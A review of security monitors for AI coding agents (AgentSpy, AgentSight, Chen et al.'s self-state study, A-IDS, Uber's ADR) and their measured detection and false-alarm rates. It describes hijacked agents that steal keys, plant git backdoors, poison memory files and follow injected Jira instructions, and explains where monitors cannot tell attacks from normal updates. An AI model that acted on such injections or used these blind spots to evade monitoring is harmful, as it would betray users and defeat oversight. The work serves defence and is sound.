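AgentSpy can raise an alert from a single system call, without analyzing the rest of the session, because each rule describes something that must never happen. With the tampered skill, opening the private key would raise one alert and connecting to the outside host would raise another. Each alert includes the rule, the system call and the responsible process, so an auditor can check it.

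The rules refer to things that every Linux machine has, such as the standard folders for login keys, and apply unchanged to any skill. If a task legitimately needs to cross the boundary, for example to reach a package registry, the auditor adds an exception for that task.

To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues used Skill-Inject, a set of 202 pairs, each combining a harmless task with a malicious instruction. They chose five cases in which the instruction sends the agent to a harmful script, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service (making a machine or service unusable), malware and backdoors. Codex did each task five times with the instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. They used the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because earlier tests had shown that it often followed such instructions.

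The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of the 25 runs with a malicious instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18, including every case of theft, destruction, denial of service and malware. It raised no alert in the 25 runs without the instruction, or in the seven where the agent had the instruction but didn't carry out the harmful action.

All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the places where Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, could send the project's code. It did this by editing settings in the project folder, where the agent is allowed to write, and it did not connect to the server. The agent therefore crossed none of AgentSpy's boundaries, and would do so only if it later sent code to that server.

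Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule for tasks that give an agent no reason to add a server. But someone has to identify those tasks beforehand. Adding a server is normal in other tasks, so this is one of the cases in which system calls alone can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

The result of four categories out of five is based on only one script per category, so a different data-theft script might stay within the boundary, or a different backdoor might cross it.

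### How far the absence of false alarms goes

The agent did something harmful in 18 of the 50 runs, so AgentSpy could have raised a false alarm only in the other 32. Even if those 32 runs were independent, having no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. The runs also repeated only five tasks, so they provide weaker evidence than runs of 32 different tasks would have.

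The choice of tasks matters because ordinary agents contact many hosts. The test's short list of trusted hosts included the model's provider. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues gave agents 77 ordinary tasks from areas such as software engineering and mathematics. With one of the three models, at least one run contacted a host other than the provider in 31 of the tasks (40%). That experiment didn't use AgentSpy's security rules, but with the same list, the network rule would presumably have fired in those tasks.

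An auditor could add the hosts each task needs, but agents don't always keep to them. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test. In eight, the agent had contacted a service irrelevant to the task. Once, for example, when checking a bibliography, Codex found no clear match in a reference database and turned to general search engines that the skill never mentioned. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an alert about an unlisted host would have been correct under the rule.

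Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found many such warnings in a much larger study of skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and ran the 4,287 whose text or code looked suspicious. Each ran in an isolated container stocked with fake keys while the researchers recorded system calls, file changes and network traffic. At least one warning sign appeared for 762 skills, and the researchers confirmed 157 of these as malicious after a manual review. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools such as password managers and security testing programs, which have good reasons to handle secrets or probe a system.

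About four in five of the skills that showed a warning sign therefore remained unconfirmed. This is a reason to doubt that AgentSpy would avoid all false alarms on a varied collection of skills. It can't be used to estimate AgentSpy's false-alarm rate, because AgentSpy has different rules and Liu and colleagues had already selected skills that looked suspicious.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes a method that may avoid some of these false alarms. It gives the agent marked placeholders instead of sensitive data and tracks where they go. An auditor can then tell a skill that only reads a password from one that sends it to an untrusted host, whereas AgentSpy's rule on secrets fires in both cases.

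Isolated runs can also miss attacks. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 suspicious skills that their runs hadn't confirmed as malicious. Of these, 93% contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60-second run limit, and 2% were attacks that needed several sessions. AgentSpy gives the agent a whole task to complete, which should exercise more of a skill, but the skill may still behave differently with another task or on another day.

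### Whether AgentSpy slows the agent

Bühler and colleagues compared running times with and without monitoring in twelve combinations of task and model, with ten runs per condition, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. Nine of the comparisons used a heavier set of recording tools from another part of the study. The other three used only Falco, as the security check does.

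With Falco, the median time was 4% longer for one task, 32% longer for another and 7% shorter for the last. Monitoring can't make an agent faster, so these differences mostly reflect variation in the agent's running time between runs. The researchers calculated that ten runs could reveal only large effects, and that confirming differences as small as these would have taken between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

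A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a small one. A small slowdown hardly matters in an audit, since nobody is waiting for the agent. A company that wanted to run Falco on every developer's machine would need a better measurement.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

AgentSpy users have to set the boundary in advance by naming the project folder, the places where secrets are kept and the hosts that the task may contact. AgentSight needs no such list because its judging model infers from the conversation what the agent should be doing, but it does require technical knowledge of each agent. According to the tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, Claude Code and Gemini CLI include their own encryption code instead of using the system's shared copy, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each program.

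The developer's request can help the judging model avoid false alarms that a fixed rule would raise. If a developer asks an agent to install a program on a company server, the agent may need a private key to log in. AgentSpy's rule on secrets would fire when a program opened the key, but a model that had the request could recognise the step as part of the job. The model could also accept a theft because it resembled a step in the job, an impression that the attacker in AgentSight's injection test tried to create.

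An attacker could also target the judging model. The model receives text from the agent's conversation, which may include the web page that hijacked the agent, and that page could contain instructions for the judge. Bühler and colleagues warn that text in an agent's session can mislead a judging model, and that such a model may give different answers about the same evidence. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attack on their judge.

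Text can't change how a fixed rule is applied, and the same system calls always produce the same alerts. An auditor can see exactly why an alert appeared. But a harmful action that the rules don't cover will never trigger an alert, as happened with all four backdoors.

The most useful error rates for a model judge with evidence from the operating system come from a different system. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested that system on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. An agent tried out each skill in an isolated container, and a group of language models then judged it. The researchers varied the evidence the models received but kept the models the same.

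| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills detected, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own text and code | 54 | 21 |
| The same, plus findings from pattern-matching scans | 28 | 3 |
| The same text and code, plus records from the container | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The records from the container covered system calls, network traffic and file changes. Adding them to the skill's own contents cut false alarms by three-quarters and raised detection, whereas adding only the scans made the models flag so few skills that they missed most of the malicious ones. This supports AgentSight's basic idea that a model judges better when it has a record of what ran.

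These figures may not apply to AgentSight, however. Truong-Le and colleagues told the agent in the container to skip dangerous steps and report them, so part of the evidence was the agent's own account. They also judged skills before use rather than monitoring live sessions. An auditor could handle five false alarms among 60 skills, a rate of about 8%, but at that rate a company whose developers ran a thousand harmless agent sessions a day would get about 80 false alarms.

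### On a developer's own machine

AgentSight is more intrusive than AgentSpy because it copies the conversation with the model, including the developer's prompts, the model's replies and any source code the agent sent to it. eunomia-bpf warns that the captured data can also include request headers and file paths, and tells users to treat all of it as sensitive. By default, AgentSight saves a recorded session in a database file in the folder where the user started it. If the judging model belongs to an outside provider, that provider also receives the session log. A company that had followed Elastic in leaving prompts out of its logs to reassure its engineers could no longer offer that reassurance if it used AgentSight.

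AgentSpy's security check needs only the system calls, which mostly reveal programs, file paths and hosts. An audit records these calls in a temporary virtual machine, so the auditor can examine a skill without collecting a developer's prompts or real keys.

AgentSight can run on a developer's own machine, but its eBPF probes work only on Linux and require administrator rights. On macOS and Windows, it falls back on the agents' own session files and loses the independent view of system calls that makes it useful. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, for example, AgentSight would have had to rely on Claude Code's own record. Even on Linux, it can't capture Cursor's conversations through eBPF because of how Cursor packages its encryption code and formats its messages.

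AgentSpy's test doesn't show how its rules would perform on a laptop. The audit assumes that the danger comes from a skill, so a clean result doesn't rule out a later attack through a false error report or a hostile web page. A laptop also holds real keys for logging in to servers, and its owner may install tools or change settings outside the project folder several times a day. Using the keys or making these changes can break AgentSpy's rules even when there is no attacker.

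Falco can monitor a live Linux machine, so a company could try AgentSpy's rules there. It would first have to measure how often they fired during its developers' ordinary work. The rules report actions but do not block them, so even a correct alert would appear only after a program had opened the key.

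## When an attack and a normal update leave the same trace

AgentSpy missed all four backdoors because the script changed settings that the agent was allowed to edit. Coding agents also keep files that shape their own behaviour, such as project notes, standing instructions and settings, and often have permission to change them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis et al., 2026) examines how well an operating system can protect such files from a hijacked agent. In the paper, a file belongs to the agent's "self-state" if changing it can influence what the agent later decides, which tools it uses or what it remembers.

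### A change that outlasts its session

Planted text on a web page affects an agent only while the text is in the model's input. If the agent copies the text into its memory file, the text can enter the input again in later sessions that have nothing to do with the page.

Cisco demonstrated this with Claude Code in April 2026. In the version it tested, the first 200 lines of each memory file went into the system prompt, the instructions that shape the model's replies. A package's install script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed Claude Code's settings, so the planted text survived new sessions and restarts. Cisco then asked the agent where to store a secret key. The agent recommended a source file that would be saved with the rest of the code, and gave no security warning. Anthropic has since removed users' memories from the system prompt, but maintains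 that scripts running under the user's account are meant to be able to change settings and memories.

A hijacked agent can also write the note itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, planted text in material such as documents and emails, then checked whether an agent stored it and whether it influenced a later session. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted entries on average, and 17% of the stored entries had an effect later. Hermes, another personal agent, stored 67%, and 65% of those had an effect later. Averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes succeeded at both steps. Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent searches for them.

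Both agents ran the same model, and other models may behave very differently. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in Memory* that GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of planted memories. In 200 attempts to plant memories that would steer an agent's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15.

The original text may be gone by the time its effect appears. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which an altered memory file made the agent refuse a later request for a simple, harmless program. An analyst who examined only that later session would find a strange rule in the agent's notes but no sign that an attacker put it there.

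Criminals already use such files. Microsoft describes malware, spread through npm packages, that can use stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude and VS Code to a victim's repositories. The files help the malware persist and give it another way to spread between developers. The malware adds them itself, without hijacking an agent.

### Two edits that look identical

Let *a* be an operation that an attacker induces on one of the agent's files, and *l* a legitimate operation on the same file. Chen and colleagues write π(*x*) for the input that a particular monitor receives about an operation *x*. The monitor's decision is a function D of that input. So if π(*a*) = π(*l*), then D(π(*a*)) = D(π(*l*)), and the monitor must flag both operations or neither, as with Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins. Better training can't help, because the inputs are identical. A monitor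 that decided partly at random would flag both with the same probability.

Suppose an agent's memory file contains two notes, one that the company keeps backups for 30 days and one that its website logs users out after 15 minutes. A developer asks the agent to record that backups now last 90 days, and the agent changes a 3 to a 9. In a different session, planted text on a web page leads the agent to change the logout time from 15 minutes to 95, which would give a thief more time to use a stolen login. Each edit replaces one digit, and each happens ten minutes after the previous write to the file. Some of the monitors in the study work from a short description of each event, which would look like this:

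| Input to the monitor | Legitimate edit *l* | Attacker's edit *a* |
|---|---|---|
| File | the memory file | the memory file |
| Operation | write | write |
| Change in size | 0 bytes | 0 bytes |
| Permissions | unchanged | unchanged |
| Time since the last such write | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |

The agent made both edits, so the account and the program are the same too. No rule based on this information can allow the first edit and stop the second.

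This limit depends on what the monitor receives. If it also received the text of the edits, π(*a*) and π(*l*) would differ, and a rule could protect the note about logout times. But a developer might want a logout limit of 95 minutes. The legitimate edit would then be identical to the attacker's, and the monitor would need other information, such as the developer's request, to distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that software in the operating system could never inspect a file's contents, or that every attack on an agent's files leaves the same trace as a normal update. In Cisco's demonstration, an installer's script changed the memory files, and a monitor that received process ancestry could have distinguished that script from the agent's usual way of saving a note.

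Reading the text doesn't reliably distinguish an attack from a normal update either. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters. The best one flagged 84% of planted texts that had recognisable signs of an attack, such as an explicit command to remember something, and 1% of harmless texts. It flagged 42.5% of planted texts that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

### What nine monitors flagged

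Chen and colleagues sorted attacks on an agent's files into 23 types. Each type combines a target (memory, instructions or configuration), a method (altering, adding, deleting or blocking access) and the size of the change, from a few bytes to a whole file. The types describe the attacks a defence should face, but the researchers don't claim to have run one of each.

The researchers ran 55 attacks. In 35, planted text led the model to make a lasting change to its own files. In the other 20, they directly carried out operations such as deletions and permission changes under the agent's account. They assumed an attacker had already hijacked the agent, so they didn't measure how often hijacking succeeds.

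The harmless runs covered coding, research questions, system operations and general office tasks. Chen and colleagues used 176 of these runs to set the monitors' baseline for normal behaviour and another 60 to count false alarms. The agent changed its own files in 32 of the 60. All runs used a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw.

Five Linux sources recorded each run: two file-notification services, the system's audit log, eBPF probes and Sysdig's software, which captured system calls. None of them lost events in the harmless runs, and in a separate check the combined record included all 16 kinds of file change that the researchers tried. Gaps in the recording are therefore unlikely to explain the monitors' errors.

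The monitors included four existing tools. AIDE compares files before and after a run. Falco, which AgentSpy also uses, ran with rules that Chen and colleagues wrote to cover the agent's own files. STIDE looks for sequences of six system calls that never occurred in normal runs, and UNICORN looks for unusual patterns in a graph of programs and files.

The researchers built the other five monitors themselves, basing them mainly on the size and timing of writes. B1 compares a write with past writes of the same kind to the same file, and flags it if the size or timing is at least two standard deviations from the average. If an agent usually adds 40 bytes to its memory file, with a standard deviation of 25, B1 flags an addition of 100 bytes because it is 2.4 standard deviations from the average. The one-digit edits in the example are 1.6 standard deviations away, so B1 would flag them only if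 their timing was unusual. B2 does the same but keeps separate averages for each workload. The last three are small statistical models trained on examples of attacks and harmless runs.

| Monitor | Attack runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged among harmless runs that changed the agent's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 |
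| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 |
| B1 | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 |
| B2 | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
| CART (a decision tree) | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |

UNICORN's totals are lower because it couldn't process some of the graphs. The five size-and-timing monitors apply to only 23 of the 55 attacks (unrelated to the 23 attack types), because the other 32 did not produce a write with a usable size. Chen and colleagues report those 32 as uncovered instead of counting them as misses, but a company would get no alert for an attack outside a monitor's scope. Of all 55 attacks, B2 detected 36% and CART 27%.

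AIDE flagged every harmless run in which the agent changed its own files and none in which it left them alone. It detects changes, and most attacks on these files change them. Unlike AIDE, STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 harmless runs in which the agent left its files alone, apparently because ordinary agent work produces new sequences of system calls all the time.

How many false alarms AIDE would raise depends on what a company's agents do. The researchers' count of file changes implies that the agent changed its own files in only 9 of 60 harmless coding runs (15%), whereas in operations work it changed an average of two files per run. AIDE would presumably have flagged those nine runs, which is far fewer than 32 in 60 but would still mean about 150 false alarms per thousand coding sessions. The coding tasks were also short benchmark exercises, and an agent may have more reason to take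 notes on a long project.

These figures are rough because the 60 harmless runs were three repetitions each of 20 tasks. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 33% to 73% for AIDE and 0% to 13% for CART.

The experiment also doesn't show how many of the errors come from identical inputs. Chen and colleagues don't count how many of the 55 attacks had the same input as a harmless case, and some errors have simpler causes. AIDE ignores the size of a change, for instance, and the learned models had only 23 attacks to learn from. A better monitor could probably improve on these results with the same data, but the argument shows that some errors would remain.

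### Who made the change, and whether it was an attack

The recordings were much better at showing who had changed a file. Chen and colleagues took 21 of the attacks in which planted text had steered the model and paired each with a harmless run. Both runs in a pair had the same task, starting files, tools and model, and differed only in the planted text. They then tried to reconstruct the provenance of each change, the chain of programs and files that led to it. They could name the changed file and trace the write to the agent in all 21 attacks and all 21 harmless runs.

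Tracing a change to the agent is attribution, which works equally well for attacks and normal updates because the agent made the change in both cases. Detecting an attack requires a difference between the two. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it could trace a change to the agent would have flagged all 42 runs.

The source of a change did not distinguish attacks from harmless updates any better. In 13 of the pairs, the material that differed was in a file, so the system could record the agent reading it. The researchers could link that read to the later write in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 harmless runs. In the other eight pairs, the material came through a message or the network, so its arrival did not appear in the record of file accesses.

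Attribution becomes useful once somebody suspects a problem. If a developer finds a strange rule in an agent's memory, provenance can show when the agent wrote it and often what the agent had read beforehand. AgentLoupe's labels serve the same purpose across sessions. Records that reveal tampering have a similar limit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that they can show that a memory entry has changed but not whether its content is harmful.

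### Blocking or undoing the change

A company could instead stop the agent from changing its files. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of altering or removing one memory file. Ordinary read-only permissions stopped only some of them. Three stricter Linux controls stopped all six, but they also stopped an update that the operator had approved. Blocking updates may be acceptable for standing instructions that rarely change, but it would prevent an agent from saving anything new to its memory.

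Backups stored under a separate account, where the agent couldn't reach them, survived an attack that also tried to destroy the backups, while those under the agent's own account did not. The protected backups also restored the files correctly in all eight further attacks that the researchers tested. But someone still has to choose which backup to restore. A planted note may go unused for weeks, so a recent backup may contain it too, while a backup from before it was planted lacks everything the agent has legitimately learned since.

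### Giving the monitor more to go on

Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system needs more context about each update. They suggest treating changes to the agent's own files as a separate security decision, for example by sending every update through a trusted program or allowing updates only at set times. A monitor could also use the file's purpose and the agent's current task. They haven't tested any combination of these. The agent's prompts and reasoning are another possible source of context.

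*PerMIT* (2026) proposes one version of this idea. The harness controls access to memory and labels each entry by its source, so text the user typed is labeled differently from text that the agent wrote or that came from an untrusted source. In the example, the label could show that the new logout time came from a web page. The labels would help only if the agent had no other way to change its memory. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that an agent's built-in file checks don't apply when the agent uses a shell command. A company would therefore have to combine the labels with one of the strict Linux controls, so that only the trusted program could write to the file.

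Labels are also hard to preserve because models paraphrase and combine what they read, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that labels can get lost in the process. Treating everything derived from a web page as untrusted would be safer but could rule out much of an agent's useful work.

### A deviation as a question of evidence

In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), Brömme, an independent researcher, starts from what a monitor can justifiably conclude. Brömme proposes A-IDS, a system that compares an agent's work with written expectations, such as a rule that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Each expectation has a version and an owner, and the monitored agent can't change it.

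A-IDS asks separately whether a recorded event matches the expectation and whether the recording was good enough to tell. The answers place each expectation in one of four states. Suppose a company requires the developer to confirm any change to an agent's memory:

- **Observed:** the records contain a valid confirmation.
- **Unobserved:** the records contain no confirmation, although everything that should have recorded one was working.
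- **Violated:** the records establish that something contrary to the rule happened, for example that the agent made the change first and the developer confirmed it afterwards.
- **Unknown:** the recording had a gap, or the records don't settle who confirmed what.

If the system observes no confirmation, the developer may still have agreed in a way it doesn't record. A violation doesn't prove an attack either, because the agent may have skipped a step by mistake or the rule may be out of date. To link a deviation to planted text, A-IDS requires an identifiable source, evidence that its content reached the agent, and a plausible path from that content to the action. It isn't enough that the agent read a suspicious page shortly before acting, and even meeting all three requirements supports only a hypothesis.

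A-IDS also keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the possible damage, so an analyst might look at a weakly supported finding about a stolen key before a well-supported one about a skipped formality. Most of the monitors in the KAUST study give only an alarm or no alarm for each run, which hides that difference.

The identical-input argument still applies to this approach. If two edits come with the same records, A-IDS must put them in the same state. It can help by requiring the company to collect records that would distinguish them, such as the developer's confirmations, and by reporting "unknown" when those records are missing. An analyst still has to deal with the unknowns, and Brömme hasn't built the system or measured how many it would produce. If a hijacked agent presents the 95-minute logout as a routine correction and the developer clicks to accept it, A-IDS will record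 the confirmation as observed.

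## Uber's monitor, which reads the agents' own records

Most of the monitors that Chen and colleagues tested never received the developer's request, which might have let them tell an attack from a normal update. Uber, the ride-hailing company, collects that request along with everything else its employees' coding agents record about a session. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in May 2026, describes the system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). Most of the researchers work at Uber or were interns there, so the company tested its own product, but it built ADR to protect itself and has released much of the code for free.

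### From local files to an alert

Uber's sensor, a small program on each employee's laptop, reads the agents' session records once an hour. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its records for 30 days by default so that a developer can resume a session. Cursor, Claude Code and Cline (another coding agent) store their histories in different formats, so the sensor has a separate reader for each. The sensor links each prompt to the model's reasoning, the tool calls that followed and their results. It also lists the MCP servers and software packages on the machine, because they show what the agent could do. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average, and the sensor sends the results to Uber's servers.

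The public version, Uber's *ADR Sensor*, also reads the files of Codex, Claude's desktop app and the Warp terminal. A record contains the user's name, the computer's name, the project folder and the full conversation.

On the servers, a cheap language model screens every event. It looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that touch credentials or permissions, and steps that seem harmless individually but are risky together. It is instructed to pass on anything that isn't clearly harmless to a more capable model, which investigates further. The second model can read the source code of the tool that the agent called, search a catalogue of known attack methods and check the company's security policies. It chooses among these sources for each case, so it might use all three for a file write but only the policies for a simple read. In the published tests, GPT-4o screened the events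 and Claude Sonnet 4 investigated those it passed on. Newer models might do better at both tasks.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a developer who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. The agent reads the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then contacts a web server. Endpoint software could record the file access and the connection, but an agent deploying software may have good reasons to do both. The session record also includes the developer's request, and summarising a ticket requires neither action.

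Uber staged a longer version of this case, based on an attack that the security company Zenity described in 2025. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and an automatic process turns it into a Jira ticket. An employee's copy of Cursor fetches the ticket through its MCP connection to Jira. The agent follows the instructions, reads credentials from settings files on the laptop and sends them to an outside address. The attacker needs only an email address to write to, because the agent can already open the employee's files. ADR flagged the injection, the access to the credentials and the outgoing transfer, and connected the three. Because the method was public and Uber ran the attack itself, the test shows how ADR works more than how often it succeeds.

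Before deploying ADR, Uber also used a group of agents called the Explorer to search for attacks that ADR would miss. One agent writes variants of known attacks, a second runs them in isolation, and a third adds the most useful ones to the catalogue that the investigating model consults. The Explorer scores each variant by the formula *F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^*α*, where *ε* is how far the attack got, *σ* is how harmless it looked and *τ* is how much damage it could do. Uber set *α* to 1.2, which gives possible damage more weight than the other two factors. The Explorer keeps the highest-scoring variants and bases the next generation on them.

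Li and colleagues guarantee that the search ends by keeping the share of survivors, multiplied by the number of new variants per survivor, below 1. If 30% survive and each produces three variants, every generation is 90% as large as the one before. The Explorer may still have missed attacks when it stops.

### Why Uber reads files instead of traffic

A company could instead send its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that inspects messages on their way to models and MCP tools. Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to build. They chose to read local files because a gateway requires changes to the agents, doesn't work with streamed replies (which a model sends piece by piece) and captures only part of the context. It would miss the list of installed packages, for example. A tool call may also reach the gateway without the prompt that led to it, so they suggest adding a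 field to MCP where the agent would state the purpose of each call.

The objection about missing prompts applies mainly to a gateway that handles only tool calls. A gateway that also handled traffic to the model would receive the developer's request and the results of earlier commands, because agents such as Codex send the whole conversation with each new prompt. It would also store its copy where no program on the laptop could edit it. Li and colleagues still list real-time prevention at an MCP gateway among their plans.

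Anthropic documents a way for Claude Code to export prompts and events without a sensor or a gateway. With this export, the company doesn't have to parse files whose format may change with the next update, but the approach works only for agents whose makers offer it.

### What ADR caught in two benchmarks

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The agent uses tools from a collection of 133 MCP servers and makes an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques, including planted instructions and tools that change their behaviour after installation. The researchers also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides prompt injections in emails, web pages and tool output. They compared ADR with three published monitors, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, which they adapted to the same tests.

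| Monitor | ADR-Bench: attacks detected, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks detected, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

On ADR-Bench, ADR detected 67% of the attacks with no false alarms. With only 42 attacks, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 50% to 80%. On AgentDojo, ADR raised false alarms on three of the 55 tasks that weren't attacks, or 5.5%. The paper's summary, "three false alarms out of 93 tasks", understates this rate because it also counts the 38 attacks, which couldn't produce a false alarm.

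ADR's detection rate on ADR-Bench varied by type of attack. ADR detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, 13 of the 19 that gained a first foothold, and five of the nine that corrupted data or the agent's reasoning. It detected only one of the five permission abuse attacks, in which an attacker exploits access the agent already has or goes beyond it. Five tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, but weakness in this category matters because a hijacked coding agent on a developer's laptop does much the same thing with the developer's account.

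When Li and colleagues removed the screening model and sent everything to the investigating model, detection rose to 80.5% and two false alarms appeared. That rate matches 33 of 41 attacks, so one attack was probably missing from that run. If so, the screening model had been discarding about five attacks, even though it was instructed to forward anything doubtful. The investigating model apparently examined most of the other attacks that ADR missed and found nothing wrong.

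Screening also saved less money than Li and colleagues suggest. They say that having a language model analyse every event in depth is prohibitively expensive, but by their figures ADR cost 2.4 cents per task with screening and 3.1 cents without it. At 10,000 sessions a day, the difference is $70 a day, though real sessions may be longer and cost more. Screening is easier to justify at 200,000 sessions a day, when it would save about half a million dollars a year.

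The comparison gives ADR an advantage over the other monitors. ADR's catalogue of attack methods appears to follow the same list of techniques that the benchmark tests, so the investigating model had notes on the kinds of attack in the benchmark. Detection fell to 58.5% without the catalogue and to 57.1% without access to the tools' source code, but hardly changed without the company policies. The other monitors did not have these sources, and the people who adapted those monitors had also built ADR and the benchmark. Outsiders can check some of this because Uber's *ADR* repository includes the detector and the benchmark tasks, but not the Explorer.

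ADR-Bench is also built around MCP tools, whereas coding agents run most of their commands through a built-in shell. The result may not hold for shell commands, because the investigating model can read an MCP tool's name and source code, but a shell command can start any program on the machine, including one the agent just wrote.

### From 260 tasks to 10,000 sessions a day

Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so even a rare error could keep analysts busy. Suppose ADR raises a false alarm on a share *p* of harmless tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 260 of them is

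(1 − *p*)^260

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.1% (1.146% before rounding), so zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1.1%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 115 false alarms a day. The 1.1% is a one-sided limit, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 1.4%.

The true false-alarm rate could also be far lower. At 0.01%, analysts would see one false alarm a day, and ADR would still very probably have raised none on the benchmark. Ruling out rates above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

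This calculation assumes that the benchmark tasks are a random sample of Uber's real sessions, but they aren't. Li and colleagues adapted some tasks from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others as variants of existing tasks. If ADR handles a task correctly, it will probably find a variant of that task easy too. A real session may also contain several requests, a large project and hours of failed attempts. So the real false-alarm rate at Uber could be above 1.1%, even though the benchmark results seem to rule that out. The only way to find out is to count false alarms in real sessions.

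The mix of attacks and harmless work in ADR-Bench also differs from production. Attacks make up 13.9% of the benchmark, which Li and colleagues describe as a low share that reflects real conditions. At Uber's volume, that share would mean about 1,400 attacks a day. Li and colleagues say elsewhere that the benchmark isn't meant to reproduce how often incidents occur, and that most kinds of attack are extremely rare in production.

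They prefer precision, the share of alerts that are correct, to catching every attack, mainly because attacks are rare and each false alarm can set off an expensive investigation. Suppose ten of Uber's 10,000 daily sessions contained an attack. At the benchmark's rates, the version of ADR without screening would catch eight of them and raise about 77 false alarms. Only about one alert in ten would be real, even though its precision on the benchmark was 94%. ALRPHFS would catch four and raise about 1,300 false alarms, too many for a team to keep reading. The version of ADR with screening would catch seven and raise between zero and about 115 false alarms.

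On these numbers, Uber lets one attack in ten go undetected to avoid perhaps 77 false alarms a day, which seems sensible for a company with limited staff. A bank or a maker of widely used software, where one stolen key could do enormous damage, might choose differently. Li and colleagues accept that no setting suits everyone, and the main way to adjust ADR is to change how readily the screening model passes cases on.

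### Ten months of alerts at Uber

Li and colleagues report that Uber had run ADR for over ten months, on more than 7,200 machines and with more than 10,000 sessions a day. Uber recorded its first session in December 2024, passed 100 a day in April 2025 and reached 10,000 a day only on 28 October, at the end of that period. Conference slides by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), also titled *ADR*, give more than 200,000 sessions a day and 30,000 machines in 2026. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would mean about 2,300 false alarms a day.

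In real sessions, however, 49% of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false. Another 34% were real problems, and 17% were suspicious but not malicious, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large body of code. Li and colleagues argue that many of the false alarms weren't errors in the benchmark's sense, because ADR was right to refer a complicated session to a person. But an analyst still had to spend time on each one, which is the reason to count false alarms.

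The 49% is the share of alerts that were false. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so nobody outside Uber can work out how often the monitor flags a harmless session. At 10,000 sessions a day, 20 alerts would include about ten false ones, a rate of 0.1%, while 200 alerts would include 98, a rate of about 1%. Both fit the published percentages. OpenAI has given a total for a comparable monitor of its own coding agents, though that monitor looks more for misbehaving models than for attackers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, and that many of them came from deliberate tests.

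The most common real problem ADR found was exposed credentials. In hundreds of serious cases, across 26 categories, passwords or keys had left the company by accident. According to Hu and colleagues, the credentials went to AI vendors, model providers and MCP servers. There were soon too many of these alerts to review by hand, and the credential had often already left by the time an alert appeared.

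Uber therefore added a check that scans prompts for credentials and can block them before they reach Cursor or Claude Code. The paper reports a precision of 97.2%, since 206 of the 212 different strings the check flagged were real credentials. Precision doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed. With the same precision, the check would have caught 69% of the credentials if employees had pasted 300 different ones into their prompts, and 21% if they had pasted 1,000.

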